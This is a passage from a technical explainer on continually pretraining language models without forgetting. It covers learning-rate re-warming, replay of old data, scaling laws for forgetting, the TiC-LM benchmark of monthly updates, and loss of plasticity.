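Another way to prevent forgetting is to stop tasks from sharing all their weights. Progressive networks add a new subnetwork for each task and freeze the old ones. After each task, PackNet removes the less useful weights so the next task can use them, and it records which weights each task uses. Hard Attention to the Task does something similar with whole units.

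New training doesn't change the old task's weights, so forgetting can fall to nearly zero, but the old task can't improve either. Progressive networks also grow with every task, and a person or program has to select the right weights for each input. Selecting them is easy if a hospital has one set for X-rays and another for clinical notes, but much harder for a general web crawl, which has no clear division into tasks. Chen and colleagues consider these methods best suited to fine-tuning.

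### How researchers measured forgetting

A method's score depends heavily on what the network has to do at test time. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) defined three settings that can all use the same data. For example, a network might learn the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9.

In task-incremental learning, the network is given the pair that the digit comes from at test time, so it only chooses between two answers. In domain-incremental learning, the network isn't given the pair, but the question is the same for every pair, such as whether the digit is even or odd. In class-incremental learning, the network has to identify the digit from all ten.

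The last setting is the hardest because the network never sees a 1 and a 2 in the same stage of training, so it gets no direct practice at telling them apart. While it trains on 8 and 9, it can lower its loss by always answering 8 or 9, which would score only about 20% on a test of all ten digits. *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* argues that networks may need replay to learn in this setting.

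Continual pretraining is closest to domain-incremental learning, because the model always predicts the next token and is given no label showing which update a piece of text belongs to.

To measure learning over a whole sequence, researchers test the network on every task after each stage of training. Suppose a developer updates a model each year and asks it multiple-choice questions about each year's events. These scores are invented:

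| Latest training data | 2023 questions | 2024 questions | 2025 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 80 | 50 | 40 |
| 2024 | 74 | 78 | 55 |
| 2025 | 70 | 76 | 79 |

Backward transfer is the effect of later training on earlier tasks, and forward transfer is the effect of earlier training on later tasks. If $R_{i,j}$ is the score on task $j$ after training on task $i$, $K$ is the number of tasks, and $b_j$ is an untrained network's score on task $j$, the usual formulas are

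$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\left(R_{K,j} - R_{j,j}\right), \qquad \text{FWT} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=2}^{K}\left(R_{j-1,j} - b_j\right)$$

Backward transfer compares the bottom row with the diagonal. Here it is the average of 70 − 80 and 76 − 78, or −6 points, and the negative sign means the model forgot. Positive backward transfer, in which new training improves old tasks, has proved hard to achieve, according to van de Ven and colleagues. Forward transfer compares the scores just above the diagonal with guessing. If guessing gives 25%, it is the average of 50 − 25 and 55 − 25, or 27.5 points.

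### Why companies made little use of these methods

The usual tests were small and artificial. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018) describes the shuffled-pixel version of MNIST as the most widely used experiment. The tasks in that experiment have nothing in common at the pixel level and change abruptly, whereas a new web crawl overlaps heavily with the last one. Some methods depend on a clear boundary between tasks because they update their memory or save a copy of the model at that point.

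The results were also hard to compare. *Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning* (2018) found almost as many test procedures as methods. It cites one method with a large reported improvement over its rivals, but that method always had access to the identity of the task and the rivals did not.

Many researchers also ruled out the simplest remedy, replay, which means storing old data and training on it again. The same paper describes the standard problem as one in which the model "is not allowed to store raw data". Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered replay impractical for large numbers of tasks because the amount of stored data would grow with each task. Some model owners can't use the old data, including hospitals that must delete patient records and firms that never had an open model's training data. But a developer that collected its own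 web text can usually keep it.

Computation limits such a developer more than storage does. A trillion tokens of plain text, about 4 terabytes, fits on one hard drive. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on it would cost about $83,000, at the chip speed and rental price in the earlier example. Van de Ven and colleagues note that existing methods often use too much storage or computation, and they cite researchers who want the field to seek the best balance between performance and resources.

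Companies could instead periodically retrain from scratch on all their data, which was expensive but dependable. Even training an old network further on old and new data together often gave unsatisfactory results, partly because networks can gradually lose their ability to learn.

### Do pretrained and larger models forget less?

Making the early networks bigger didn't stop them from forgetting, but pretraining helped a great deal. At a 1993 workshop, Phil Hetherington described networks that had first learned many items similar to the ones they would later learn in sequence. French reports in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks* that this "virtually eliminated" catastrophic forgetting, as measured by how quickly a network could relearn the old items. Pretraining made the network's representations of new items overlap less, so learning one interfered less with the others.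 A network that has already learned the regularities of a subject also needs smaller changes to learn another example of it.

The networks were tiny, but the explanation should also apply to a language model trained on trillions of tokens. If it does, pretraining probably protects a model less when the new data is in an unfamiliar language than when it is another year of English news. Bell and colleagues describe today's pretrained models as less prone to catastrophic forgetting than earlier networks.

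The evidence on whether larger models forget less is mixed. Kirkpatrick and colleagues give a reason to expect that they do. When a network has more weights than a task needs, many settings of those weights work equally well, so a setting that suits a new task is more likely to lie near the one learned for the old task. But Hou and colleagues cite a study of repeated fine-tuning in which language models lost knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, and the loss grew as model size increased from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. The larger models may have lost more because they started with higher scores, but their size didn't prevent forgetting.

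## How is pretraining continued without erasing what the model knew?

The standard recipe combines replay, one of the oldest remedies for forgetting, with changes to the learning rate. Starting from the old weights, the model's owner raises the learning rate again (re-warming), lowers it over the course of the update (re-decaying), and mixes some old text into the new (replay). Ibrahim and colleagues tested this on models of 405 million and 10 billion parameters. The updated models performed almost as well as fully retrained ones, and the updates used at most half the computation.

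### Why a finished model learns slowly

An ordinary pretraining run starts with a short warm-up, in which the learning rate climbs in a straight line from zero to a maximum:

$$\eta_t = \eta_{max} \cdot \frac{t}{T_{warmup}}$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$, and $T_{warmup}$ is the number of warm-up steps. The rate then follows half of a cosine wave down to a minimum:

$$\eta_t = \eta_{min} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\eta_{max} - \eta_{min})\,(1 + \cos \pi u)$$

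Here $u$ is the fraction of the decay completed. The rate starts at $\eta_{max}$, when $u$ is 0 and the cosine is 1, and falls to $\eta_{min}$, when $u$ is 1 and the cosine is −1. Ibrahim and colleagues used a maximum of 0.0003 and a minimum of 0.00003, so the rate is 0.000165 halfway through the decay and about 0.000037 nine tenths of the way through.

A high learning rate moves the weights far in each step, but the steps keep overshooting the best values. Lowering the rate reduces the overshooting, and the loss drops quickly. By the end of pretraining, the steps are about a tenth of their largest size, so continuing at that rate on new data takes many more steps to move the weights equally far.

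A model can still learn at a tiny learning rate. Ibrahim and colleagues kept one model's learning rate at 0.00003 throughout an update on German text, and it still ended with a lower loss on German than a model retrained on English and German together. Of the updated models, it learned the least German and forgot the least English.

### Raising the rate and lowering it again

The basic recipe raises the learning rate back to its original maximum over the first 1% of the update, then lowers it again along a cosine curve. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a model whose rate was raised and kept high learned a new collection of English text less well than one whose rate stayed at the minimum. Models whose rate was raised and then lowered learned the new text best, in both English and German.

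Doubling the new peak learning rate made the models learn more and forget more, and halving it made them learn and forget less. The length of the warm-up hardly mattered. Skipping the warm-up made the loss spike briefly, but after 50 billion tokens, models trained with and without it were about equal.

Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023) had seen much the same in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, using a 410-million-parameter model without replay. Their results also suggest that a short update may not need re-warming. A constant learning rate gave the lowest loss on the new text for the first 100 billion tokens. After 200 billion, it gave a higher loss than even training a model from scratch on only the new text.

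Re-warming itself does some damage. Ibrahim and colleagues re-warmed a model while continuing to train it on the same collection it had already learned, and its loss still rose by up to 0.1. With new English text and the same schedule, the loss on the old collection rose by up to 0.35, so perhaps 30% of that early rise came from the larger steps rather than the new text. The model trained only on the old collection was also slow to recover.

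### Mixing in old text

Replaying old data repairs most of the damage. To compare models fairly, Ibrahim and colleagues used compute-equivalent replay, in which each old token replaces a new one. If the new collection has 100 billion tokens, then with 5% replay the model trains on 95 billion of them and 5 billion old tokens.

They first trained models on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English collection from 2020. One update used 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English collection that draws on many of the same sources and has far fewer duplicates. Another used 200 billion tokens of German web pages. For comparison, they trained models from random weights on the old and new collections together, which took 600 billion tokens for the English pair and 500 billion for English and German. The table gives the final losses for the models with 405 million parameters.

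| Training | Loss on old text | Loss on new text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlimPajama, no replay | 2.44 | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| SlimPajama, 1% replay | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.38 |
| SlimPajama, 5% replay | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.37 |
| SlimPajama, 50% replay | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.35 |
| Retrained on Pile and SlimPajama | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.35 |
| German, no replay | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
| German, 1% replay | 2.83 | 1.12 | 1.97 |
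| German, 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| German, 50% replay | 2.24 | 1.22 | 1.73 |
| Retrained on Pile and German | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

Before the updates, the model's loss on the Pile was 2.17, equivalent to choosing among about nine equally likely tokens. After the German update, the equivalent number of tokens was 35 without replay and about 10 with 25% replay.

Even a small amount of replay prevents much of the forgetting. In the English update, 1% replay removed two thirds of it. The same amount removed about half in the German update, where the data changed more, so a larger change needs more replay. The models still learned the new text almost as well with replay. The model with 25% replay trained on a quarter less German than the one without, and its German loss was only 0.05 higher.

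*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) proposes that replay works by changing where training converges, from weights that suit only the new text to weights that suit both old and new. The model also already knows the old text when training begins, so the replayed pages only have to restore what it has forgotten.

With their 10-billion-parameter model, Ibrahim and colleagues tested only the English update. The average loss was 1.99 without replay, 1.89 with 5% replay and 1.87 with full retraining. Without replay, forgetting was slightly lower in the larger model than in the small one (0.23 against 0.27), which is weak evidence that size reduces forgetting.

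The updated model's average score on English benchmarks was also close to the retrained model's, at 47.7 against 48.0. A clear exception was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects, on which the updated model scored 28.8% and the retrained one 37.8%. Guessing gives 25%. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that their models were trained on too little text to do well on this test, and they cite a later model whose MMLU score rose during an update with 60% replay. They ran each experiment only once, so it's hard to know whether the gap was due to chance.

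### How much the comparison proves

Ibrahim and colleagues set out to match retraining and treated the retrained model as an upper bound, although their German update with 50% replay finished with a lower loss than retraining on both kinds of text. For one update of this size, an owner who already has a model doesn't seem to lose much by keeping it. The comparison doesn't show whether the money spent on retraining would have bought a better model if the owner had also changed the design or the data filtering.

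All the models also kept the tokenizer built for the Pile. A tokenizer made mostly for English splits German words into more pieces, and many of those pieces are easy to guess from the ones before. This probably partly explains why the German losses in the table are so low, and they don't show that the models were better at German than at English. For a language or notation less like the text in the Pile, the old tokenizer could become the main obstacle. Replacing it isn't simple, because the model's weights include a learned entry for every token in the vocabulary.

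Long sequences of updates raise further problems, but the main experiments had a single update after the first training run, and the longest test of new schedules had three stages of similar text. Even within one collection, SlimPajama, Ibrahim and colleagues got poor results when they trained a model on one source at a time, and they advise mixing the sources instead.

### Schedules that never fully decay

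If re-warming causes forgetting, the owner could avoid letting the rate fall so far in the first place. Ibrahim and colleagues tried what they call infinite learning rate schedules. The rate warms up once, cools to a moderate constant value $\eta_{const}$, and stays there for as long as there is data. When the owner wants to release a model, a short final phase lowers the rate quickly:

$$\eta_t = \eta_{const}^{\,1-u}\;\eta_{min}^{\,u}$$

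Here $u$ is the fraction of the final phase completed, so the rate falls from $\eta_{const}$ to $\eta_{min}$ by the same percentage at every step.

The owner saves a checkpoint just before the final phase. Users get the decayed copy, which performs better. The next update starts from the saved checkpoint, where the learning rate is still $\eta_{const}$ and doesn't need to be re-warmed. The owner also doesn't have to choose the number of training tokens in advance, which a cosine schedule would require.

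Models trained with these schedules on three successive 100-billion-token pieces of SlimPajama did about as well as models trained with repeated cosine decay, and they forgot almost nothing. This test was easy because all three pieces contained the same kind of data. *Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) describes a harder test, in which a 570-million-parameter model was trained on 100 billion tokens each of English web text, code and German. After the code stage, the average score on general benchmarks was as follows:

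| Schedule | No replay | 50% replay |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated cosine | 38.6 | 46.4 |
| Constant rate of 0.0001, then decay | 40.1 | 46.4 |
| Constant rate of 0.0002, then decay | 39.3 | 46.8 |

Replay added six to eight points, and the new schedule added at most one and a half. The schedule is probably worth using, since it requires almost nothing extra, but it can't replace old data. Without replay, the lower constant rate also left the model slightly worse at code than the cosine schedule did.

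An owner who starts from somebody else's model often has to use the fully decayed version, because most developers publish only that one. Gupta and colleagues tried earlier checkpoints from a cosine run and found no benefit. But Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, found that the less a model's learning rate had fallen by the end of pretraining, the better it learned new text, with or without re-warming. The results may be compatible, because an early checkpoint from a cosine run has a higher learning rate but has also been trained on less text, while Wang and colleagues deliberately varied how far the rate had fallen. Wang and colleagues ask developers of open models to publish a version saved before the decay.

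### Which old text to replay

A fixed share of randomly chosen old text spends much of its budget on pages that the model still predicts well. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, let old and new examples compete for places in each training batch. The score of an example $x$ is

$$\rho(x) = \ell_{now}(x) - \ell_{ref}(x)$$

where $\ell_{now}$ is the current model's loss on the example and $\ell_{ref}$ is the loss of a reference model. For old text, the reference is the model before the update, so the score measures forgetting. For new text, it is a specialist model trained only on the new data, so the score estimates how much is left to learn. If the loss on an old page has risen from 2.0 to 2.6, the page scores 0.6 and beats a new page whose loss could fall from 3.0 to 2.7.

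At the start of an update, all the old pages score zero and the model trains almost entirely on new text. The share of replayed old text then grows as the model starts to forget. A 12-billion-parameter model trained this way on legal text forgot 43% less than one trained with a fixed 10% replay, and it learned the legal text equally well. In a German update, replay settled at 24% overall, concentrated on the subjects the model forgot most.

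The comparison holds the number of training tokens equal, but not the computation. The method scores two candidates for every example it trains on, and a forward pass takes about a third of the arithmetic of a training step, so scoring adds around two thirds to the computation for the update. The owner also has to train the specialist first. For many owners, a few short trials with different fixed shares would take less computation. *When to Review* (2026) proposes another way to choose examples, borrowed from the spaced repetition people use with flashcards.

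Varying the replayed text also helps the model retain old facts. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* compares two ways of replaying biographies of people the model had learned about. Spreading the replay widely protected old facts better than replaying two biographies each for half of the people and none for the rest, with about the same amount of replayed text.

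Developers who don't have a model's original training data can replay substitute data. Thede and colleagues did this with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose training data is private, using data from Nvidia's Nemotron models. When they updated the model on legal text, general loss rose by 0.031 with their method and by 0.075 with fixed 10% replay of the same substitute data. Their method had a smaller advantage on tests of Qwen's abilities, probably because the substitute data didn't match those abilities well.

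The model can also generate its own replay text, an updated version of the substitute data that Anthony Robins tried in 1995. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that this eliminated forgetting in a tiny model that learned to add, reverse and sort numbers, one task after another. In a test with ordinary language, text sampled from the model was good enough to replace real pretraining data. It is much less clear whether this would hold across hundreds of billions of new tokens.

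### Predicting forgetting before the update

Trial runs at full size are expensive, so researchers fit scaling laws, formulas that predict a large run's loss from smaller ones. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, trained models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters further on 12 kinds of text. Their law for the loss on old data after the update is

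$$\mathcal{L}_{pt} = \mathcal{L}_{pt}^0 + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\left((1 + Bp)N\right)^{\alpha}} + E$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{pt}^0$ is the loss on old data before the update.
- $D$ is the number of distinct new tokens. More new text means longer training and more forgetting.
- $N$ is the number of parameters. Larger models forget less.
- $p$ is the share of old text in the mix. $B$ is usually in the hundreds or thousands, so a small $p$ protects the model as much as a large increase in size would.
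- $E$ is a small rise that remains whatever the mix. It was about 0.05 for nearly every kind of text, and it appears because the update uses a higher learning rate than the end of pretraining did.
- $A$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each kind of text.

For computer code from GitHub, the fitted values are $A = 85$, $B = 1{,}512$, $E = 0.05$, $\alpha = 0.61$ and $\beta = 0.33$. With 30 million new tokens, the formula gives roughly these rises in the old loss:

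| Parameters | No replay | 1% replay |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 1.27 billion | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The law's average error was about 0.5%. When Bethune and colleagues fitted it only to the smaller models and datasets, it still predicted results for the larger ones to within 1%. They conclude that 1% of old data is enough to prevent most forgetting. That rule fits their small updates of 30 million tokens, but the updates in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments were thousands of times larger, and there 1% replay left the German model far worse at English.

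Wang and colleagues modelled the whole course of an update rather than only its end. In their law, the loss at any step is the loss that the model would have reached by continuing on its old data, plus a term for the change of data:

$$\Delta L = B\left(1 - (1 + E \cdot S)^{-\beta}\right)$$

The letters have new meanings here. $S$ is the sum of the learning rates of all the steps in the update so far, so it reflects both the number of steps and their size. At the start, $S$ and the whole term are zero. As $S$ grows, the term approaches $B$, quickly at first and then more slowly, at a pace set by $E$ and $\beta$. $B$ is positive for old text and negative for new text. The term was the same however long the model had been pretrained, and it hardly differed between models of 106 million and 1.7 billion parameters.

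Some forgetting is permanent unless the model trains on old data again. When a thoroughly trained model is updated on very different text, its loss on the old text never returns to its original level, however long the update lasts. If the model has had little pretraining, or the new text resembles the old, that loss rises at first but can later fall below where it started.

Such a law, when fitted to one pair of collections, is a poor guide to the replay share for another. In the version that Wang and colleagues fitted for replay, replacing 10% of the new text with old reduces the change-of-data term for old text by only about 2%, and replacing half reduces it by about 17%. Ibrahim and colleagues measured far larger effects from far less replay. Differences between the collections may explain this. The Pile contains emails, court opinions and parliamentary debates, which SlimPajama has no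 separate sources for, and a little replay could be enough to maintain a model's performance on them.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes a law by Que and colleagues that predicts the best mixture of general and specialist text from the model's size and the amount of data. But *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) warns that the best ratio can shift when either changes. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest the simpler method of starting several updates with different replay shares and stopping them early, because the differences show up soon.

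The learning rate may be easier to predict. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (Zhou, Diao and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much computation a new model would need, starting from random weights, to match the existing model's loss on the new data. It adds the computation planned for the update and uses the total to predict the best learning rate. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the predicted rate was 0.00005, which gave an average benchmark score of 51.3. A rate of 0.00003 gave 51.0, and 0.0005 gave 47.6. A modest error in the rate therefore has little effect, but a tenfold error damages the model, especially at mathematics.

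Even a well-tuned update improves a model less if the model has already been pretrained on a lot of data. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, found that the longer the original pretraining lasted, the more slowly the loss falls with each additional token of new training. Developers now often pretrain small models on trillions of tokens, so the open models that need the least compute to update may also improve least.

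## Does continued pretraining still work after a hundred updates?

Most tests of re-warming and replay involved one large update. A model updated every month will go through more than a hundred updates in ten years, and small losses from each could add up. *TiC-LM* (2025), a benchmark from Apple and the University of Washington, covers eleven years of web pages. A model updated 113 times roughly matched or beat a series of seven models retrained from scratch, with 2.6 times less computation. It did so only when the updates replayed plenty of old text, and not on every subject.

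### Eleven years of web pages in date order

The training data comes from 114 releases of Common Crawl, dated May 2013 to July 2024. Models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters train on one release at a time, to simulate regular updates over those years. In the smaller runs, of 220 billion tokens, half the tokens come from the first month, because an owner would want a reasonably good model before releasing it. The other 113 months share the remaining 110 billion tokens, a little under 1 billion each. The 3-billion-parameter model also had larger runs of 440 billion tokens.

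For comparison, the researchers trained a new model from scratch roughly every two years, ending in July 2024. They trained each one on a mixture of all the months available by its date, using as many tokens as the 220-billion-token run had used by then. The seven models used 1.16 trillion tokens in total. Between retrainings, the comparison uses the most recent model, which can be up to two years out of date.

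The researchers tuned their settings on only the first ten months, since a real owner can't tune on future data. They then tested checkpoints from across the run on held-out text from across the eleven years, and scored each one as

$$R_{i,j} = E_{i,j} - E^*_j$$

Here $E_{i,j}$ is the loss that a model trained through month $i$ has on text from month $j$, and $E^*_j$ is the loss of the July 2024 retrained model on the same text. Subtracting $E^*_j$ corrects for some months being harder to predict than others. Lower scores are better, and a score of 0.08 means a perplexity about 8% higher than the July 2024 model's.

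The backward score averages these results over months before the checkpoint's date, and the forward score over months after it. Unlike the usual measure of backward transfer, the backward score compares the model with a retrained one rather than with its own earlier performance. These are the scores of the 3-billion-parameter models on general web text, with 440 billion tokens for each updated model:

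| Method | Backward | Same month | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated cosine | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Repeated cosine, declining peaks | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.152 |
| Learning without forgetting | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Half replay, declining peaks | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Equal replay of every month | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
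| Retrained series | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

"Repeated cosine" means raising and lowering the learning rate in every round. With declining peaks, the maximum rate also falls from round to round.

Repeating the cosine learning-rate schedule alone gave the best results on the current month, but the model forgot a lot after a few years. Using replayed older data for half of each update and lowering the peak learning rate over successive updates gave better results than the retrained series on the current and later months, and practically tied with it on earlier ones. On the news and Wikipedia pages within the crawls, this combination beat the series on all six scores.

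The forward scores hardly differ between methods because no method can predict the steady drift in document length, topic and parts of speech that Thomas and colleagues measured in web collections.

### What the retrained models did better

By July 2024 the updated model had read 440 billion tokens, twice the 220 billion read by the model retrained that month. Retraining produced better models when the token counts were equal. With only 220 billion tokens, half replay with declining peaks scored 0.025 on earlier months and 0.055 on the same month, both worse than the retrained series.

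Updating does better over the whole period because each round builds on earlier computation, while each retraining discards it. The retrained series also has lower same-month scores because its models go out of date between retrainings. An owner who needed only one model, in July 2024, would do better to train it from scratch. Retraining every month to keep the model fresh would take 114 runs and, on the benchmark's token schedule, about 18.8 trillion tokens, 43 times as many as the larger updating run.

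### How much replay a long series needs

As in Ibrahim and colleagues' tests, replayed tokens replace new ones. With half replay, half of each month's token budget goes to the new crawl and the other half is split among all the earlier crawls. By the last round, each of the 113 earlier months gets about 0.4% of the tokens.

Equal replay gives every month an equal share of the tokens, so the newest month gets $1/t$ of them at round $t$, or less than 1% by the last round. In a 220-billion-token run, the final update would contain about 8.5 million new tokens. Across all 113 updates, roughly 4 billion of the 110 billion tokens would come from the crawl that was newest at each update, compared with 55 billion under half replay.

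Equal replay therefore prevents forgetting but leaves the model out of date. Its same-month score of 0.044 was worse than the score of the series retrained every two years. TiC-CLIP, an image-text benchmark, recommended equal replay, but the benchmark had only about a tenth as many rounds, so the share of new data never became as small.

Half replay seems to offer a much better trade-off than elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights. Compared with repeated cosine alone, half replay improved the backward score by 0.075 and worsened the same-month score by 0.018. Elastic weight consolidation improved the backward score by only 0.027 and worsened the same-month score by 0.022.

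Learning without forgetting, which trains the model to imitate its previous version, made no difference to any of the three scores. The previous version is only one month old and the model imitates it only on new text, so imitating it probably does little to preserve what the model knew about pages from 2013. Both methods also need extra memory and time for their loss terms and copies of the model, which the comparison doesn't include because it counts only tokens.

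Model size mattered less than replay. In the 220-billion-token runs without replay, the backward score was 0.079 for the 1-billion-parameter model and about 9% lower, at 0.072, for the 3-billion-parameter model. Half replay cut both scores by about two thirds, to 0.028 and 0.024.

### Why small updates need a lower learning rate

The best peak learning rate for the monthly updates was 0.0001, 30 times lower than the peak for the first month. Higher peaks made every score worse. Lower peaks reduced forgetting, but the model learned less from the new crawl. This result appears to contradict Ibrahim and colleagues, who got good results by raising the rate back to its original maximum.

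The size of the updates probably explains the difference. Ibrahim and colleagues updated their models on 200 or 300 billion tokens at a time, while the monthly updates in *TiC-LM* have a few billion at most. Re-warming damages the model, which has time to recover during a large update but may not during a small one. A monthly schedule would also repeat that damage 113 times. Each month's crawl also resembles the last, so the model doesn't need to change much.

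Öncel and colleagues got a similar result with single updates of 6 to 40 billion tokens. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, at nine peak learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.0003. Its scores on questions about the news were best at around 0.00003 and fell sharply at the highest rate. But its average score on general tests was still rising at that rate, so an owner who tuned on those alone could choose a rate that damages the model's memory for facts.

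They also compared 191 pairs of results from different models, learning rates and other settings. For every additional question a model learned to answer, it lost about 0.6 answers it had previously got right. None of the settings gave large gains with almost no losses.

Declining learning-rate peaks reduce the damage over a long series, but they also slow learning. Adding them to half replay worsened the same-month score from 0.007 to 0.016. If the peaks kept falling for another hundred rounds, the model would presumably learn very little from each new crawl.

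### Old text helps some subjects and hurts others

A single replay share can't suit every subject. *TiC-LM* also tests models on questions and answers from the Stack Exchange websites, which include the programming site Stack Overflow, and on documentation for two Python libraries. NumPy, for numerical work, dates from 1995. PyTorch, for training neural networks, dates from 2016. The table gives same-month scores for the 440-billion-token runs, without declining peaks:

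| Test text | No replay | Half replay | Equal replay | Retrained series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics questions | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 | −0.028 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.008 |
| Stack Overflow | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 | 0.057 |

Replay helped with mathematics because the subject changes slowly and the most useful crawls date from before February 2016. NumPy also appears most in the older crawls. Without replay, the models got better at NumPy until about 2016 and then gradually forgot it.

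Stack Overflow changes faster, so training on old pages is mostly wasted. The effect is even stronger for PyTorch, because much of the replayed text is older than the library. The model without replay beat the retrained series here because the series also trains on many old pages.

An owner could perhaps replay a lot of mathematics and only a few programming questions, though the benchmark didn't test this. Choosing old pages by how much the model has forgotten, as Thede and colleagues did, might have a similar effect without anyone sorting the subjects by hand.

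A higher loss on an old crawl doesn't always mean the model has lost facts. On Wikipedia passages that hadn't changed between versions, repeated cosine with declining peaks had a backward score of 0.010 without replay, better than the retrained series at 0.013. The models often did best on a given month's Wikipedia text years after training on that month's crawl. Later crawls repeat many of the same facts, and some of the loss on old crawls probably comes from things like outdated page formatting.

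Öncel and colleagues saw the same effect in a single update. They did not deliberately replay any old data, yet five of their six models improved on questions about news from before their original cutoffs. New crawls revisit so many old addresses that they in effect replay some of the old data. Removing every page the model had already seen would remove this protection.

### A small gap on standard tests

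Retraining still scores slightly higher on standard tests. *TiC-LM* reports the final models' average accuracy on 22 general tasks as 50.6% for the July 2024 retrained model, 50.1% for half replay, 49.6% for repeated cosine and 49.3% for half replay with declining peaks. Repeated runs varied by about 0.3 points, so the gap between retraining and half replay is small, but the other two methods' gaps are probably real.

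The starting model may contribute as much to the gap as the monthly order does. After training on May 2013 alone, it already scored 48.5%. Training it further on the other 113 months, all shuffled together, raised the score to only 49.9%, which didn't close the gap either. These tests are also a weak measure of updating, since eleven years of new text moved the average by less than two points.

The benchmark's tests of dated knowledge measure only how well a model predicts text. The researchers tried to build versions that scored answers as right or wrong, but the results were too noisy at this scale. They also used the same tokenizer throughout, although the language of the web changed over those eleven years.

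### Training a larger model in date order

In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) trained a 6-billion-parameter model on Common Crawl data in date order from 2018 to 2025. The training data totaled 2.5 trillion tokens, or about 315 billion for each year. They never fully decayed the learning rate in the main run, and for each test they decayed it on a separate copy of the model.

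A model trained on web pages in date order lagged on general tests for much of its training behind a model of the same design and token budget trained on shuffled pages from 2020 to 2024, but it caught up in the final third. It was also better on recent facts, such as who coached a basketball team in 2024, while the shuffled model was better on older ones. The two models didn't train on the same pages, and the date-ordered one had an advantage because its data included crawls from 2025, which also discuss events of 2024. Still, the result is good evidence that training on web pages in date order needn't make a model weaker overall.

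Date order may even make the next update easier. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, trained small models on invented biographies of people who changed jobs and cities between 2000 and 2024. Models that read the records in date order did poorly on earlier years, but they needed 27% to 58% fewer training steps to learn a new fact than models that read them shuffled. Zhao and Zhu estimate the number of steps as

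$$\hat{N} = \frac{D_0}{\eta A \lVert g_0 \rVert_1}$$

$D_0$ is how far the new answer starts behind the old one in log probability, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $A$ is a fitted constant. $\lVert g_0 \rVert_1$ is the size of the initial gradient, which measures how strongly the first correction pushes on the weights. In one pair of 110-million-parameter models, the date-ordered model started 1.27 times further behind than the shuffled model, but its initial gradient was 2.82 times as large. The date-ordered model replaced an old fact in 51 steps, while the shuffled model took 88.

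Those models forgot earlier years much more than a model trained on real crawls probably would. An old employer disappears from the invented records once the person changes jobs, whereas old news stays on the web for years.

### Can a model wear out?

Long training can also make a network worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge trained models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens for each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

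Practice in other languages at first helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but all the models eventually got slower at it. The decline began after the first cycle for models of 5 and 12 million parameters, and after the seventh for one of 83 million. The researchers fitted a formula to the round at which it starts:

$$T = 0.000013\,P^{0.8269}$$

Here $T$ counts rounds of one language each, and $P$ counts the model's parameters, excluding token embeddings. Doubling $P$ therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For 1 billion parameters, the formula gives 360 rounds, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For 3 billion, it gives about 4.5 trillion tokens, ten times what the larger *TiC-LM* runs used, so those runs were probably too short to show the decline.

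Three of the small models also lost plasticity when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so frequent updates aren't the only cause. With mixed training, though, the 27-million-parameter model fell below its initial learning speed after 475 billion tokens instead of 320 billion. Some units became almost inactive and some attention layers stopped picking out relevant words, but neither change consistently matched the loss of plasticity.

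The largest model in the experiment had 314 million parameters, so predictions for models of several billion are very uncertain. The formula also predicts when learning begins to slow, which may be long before a model's owner would notice. For a model of 8 billion parameters, it puts that point at about 10 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1 8B had already been trained on about 15 trillion before Öncel and colleagues updated it, which may be one reason it learned so little from their newer pages.

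## How are vision and image-text models kept up to date?

Vision models also go out of date. The best-tested way to update them is to continue training from the last checkpoint while replaying old data, which also works for text models. Most of the evidence comes from CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects images with text. There is much less evidence on assistants that answer questions about images, and even less on models that generate images or video.

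### How CLIP learns, and why pictures date

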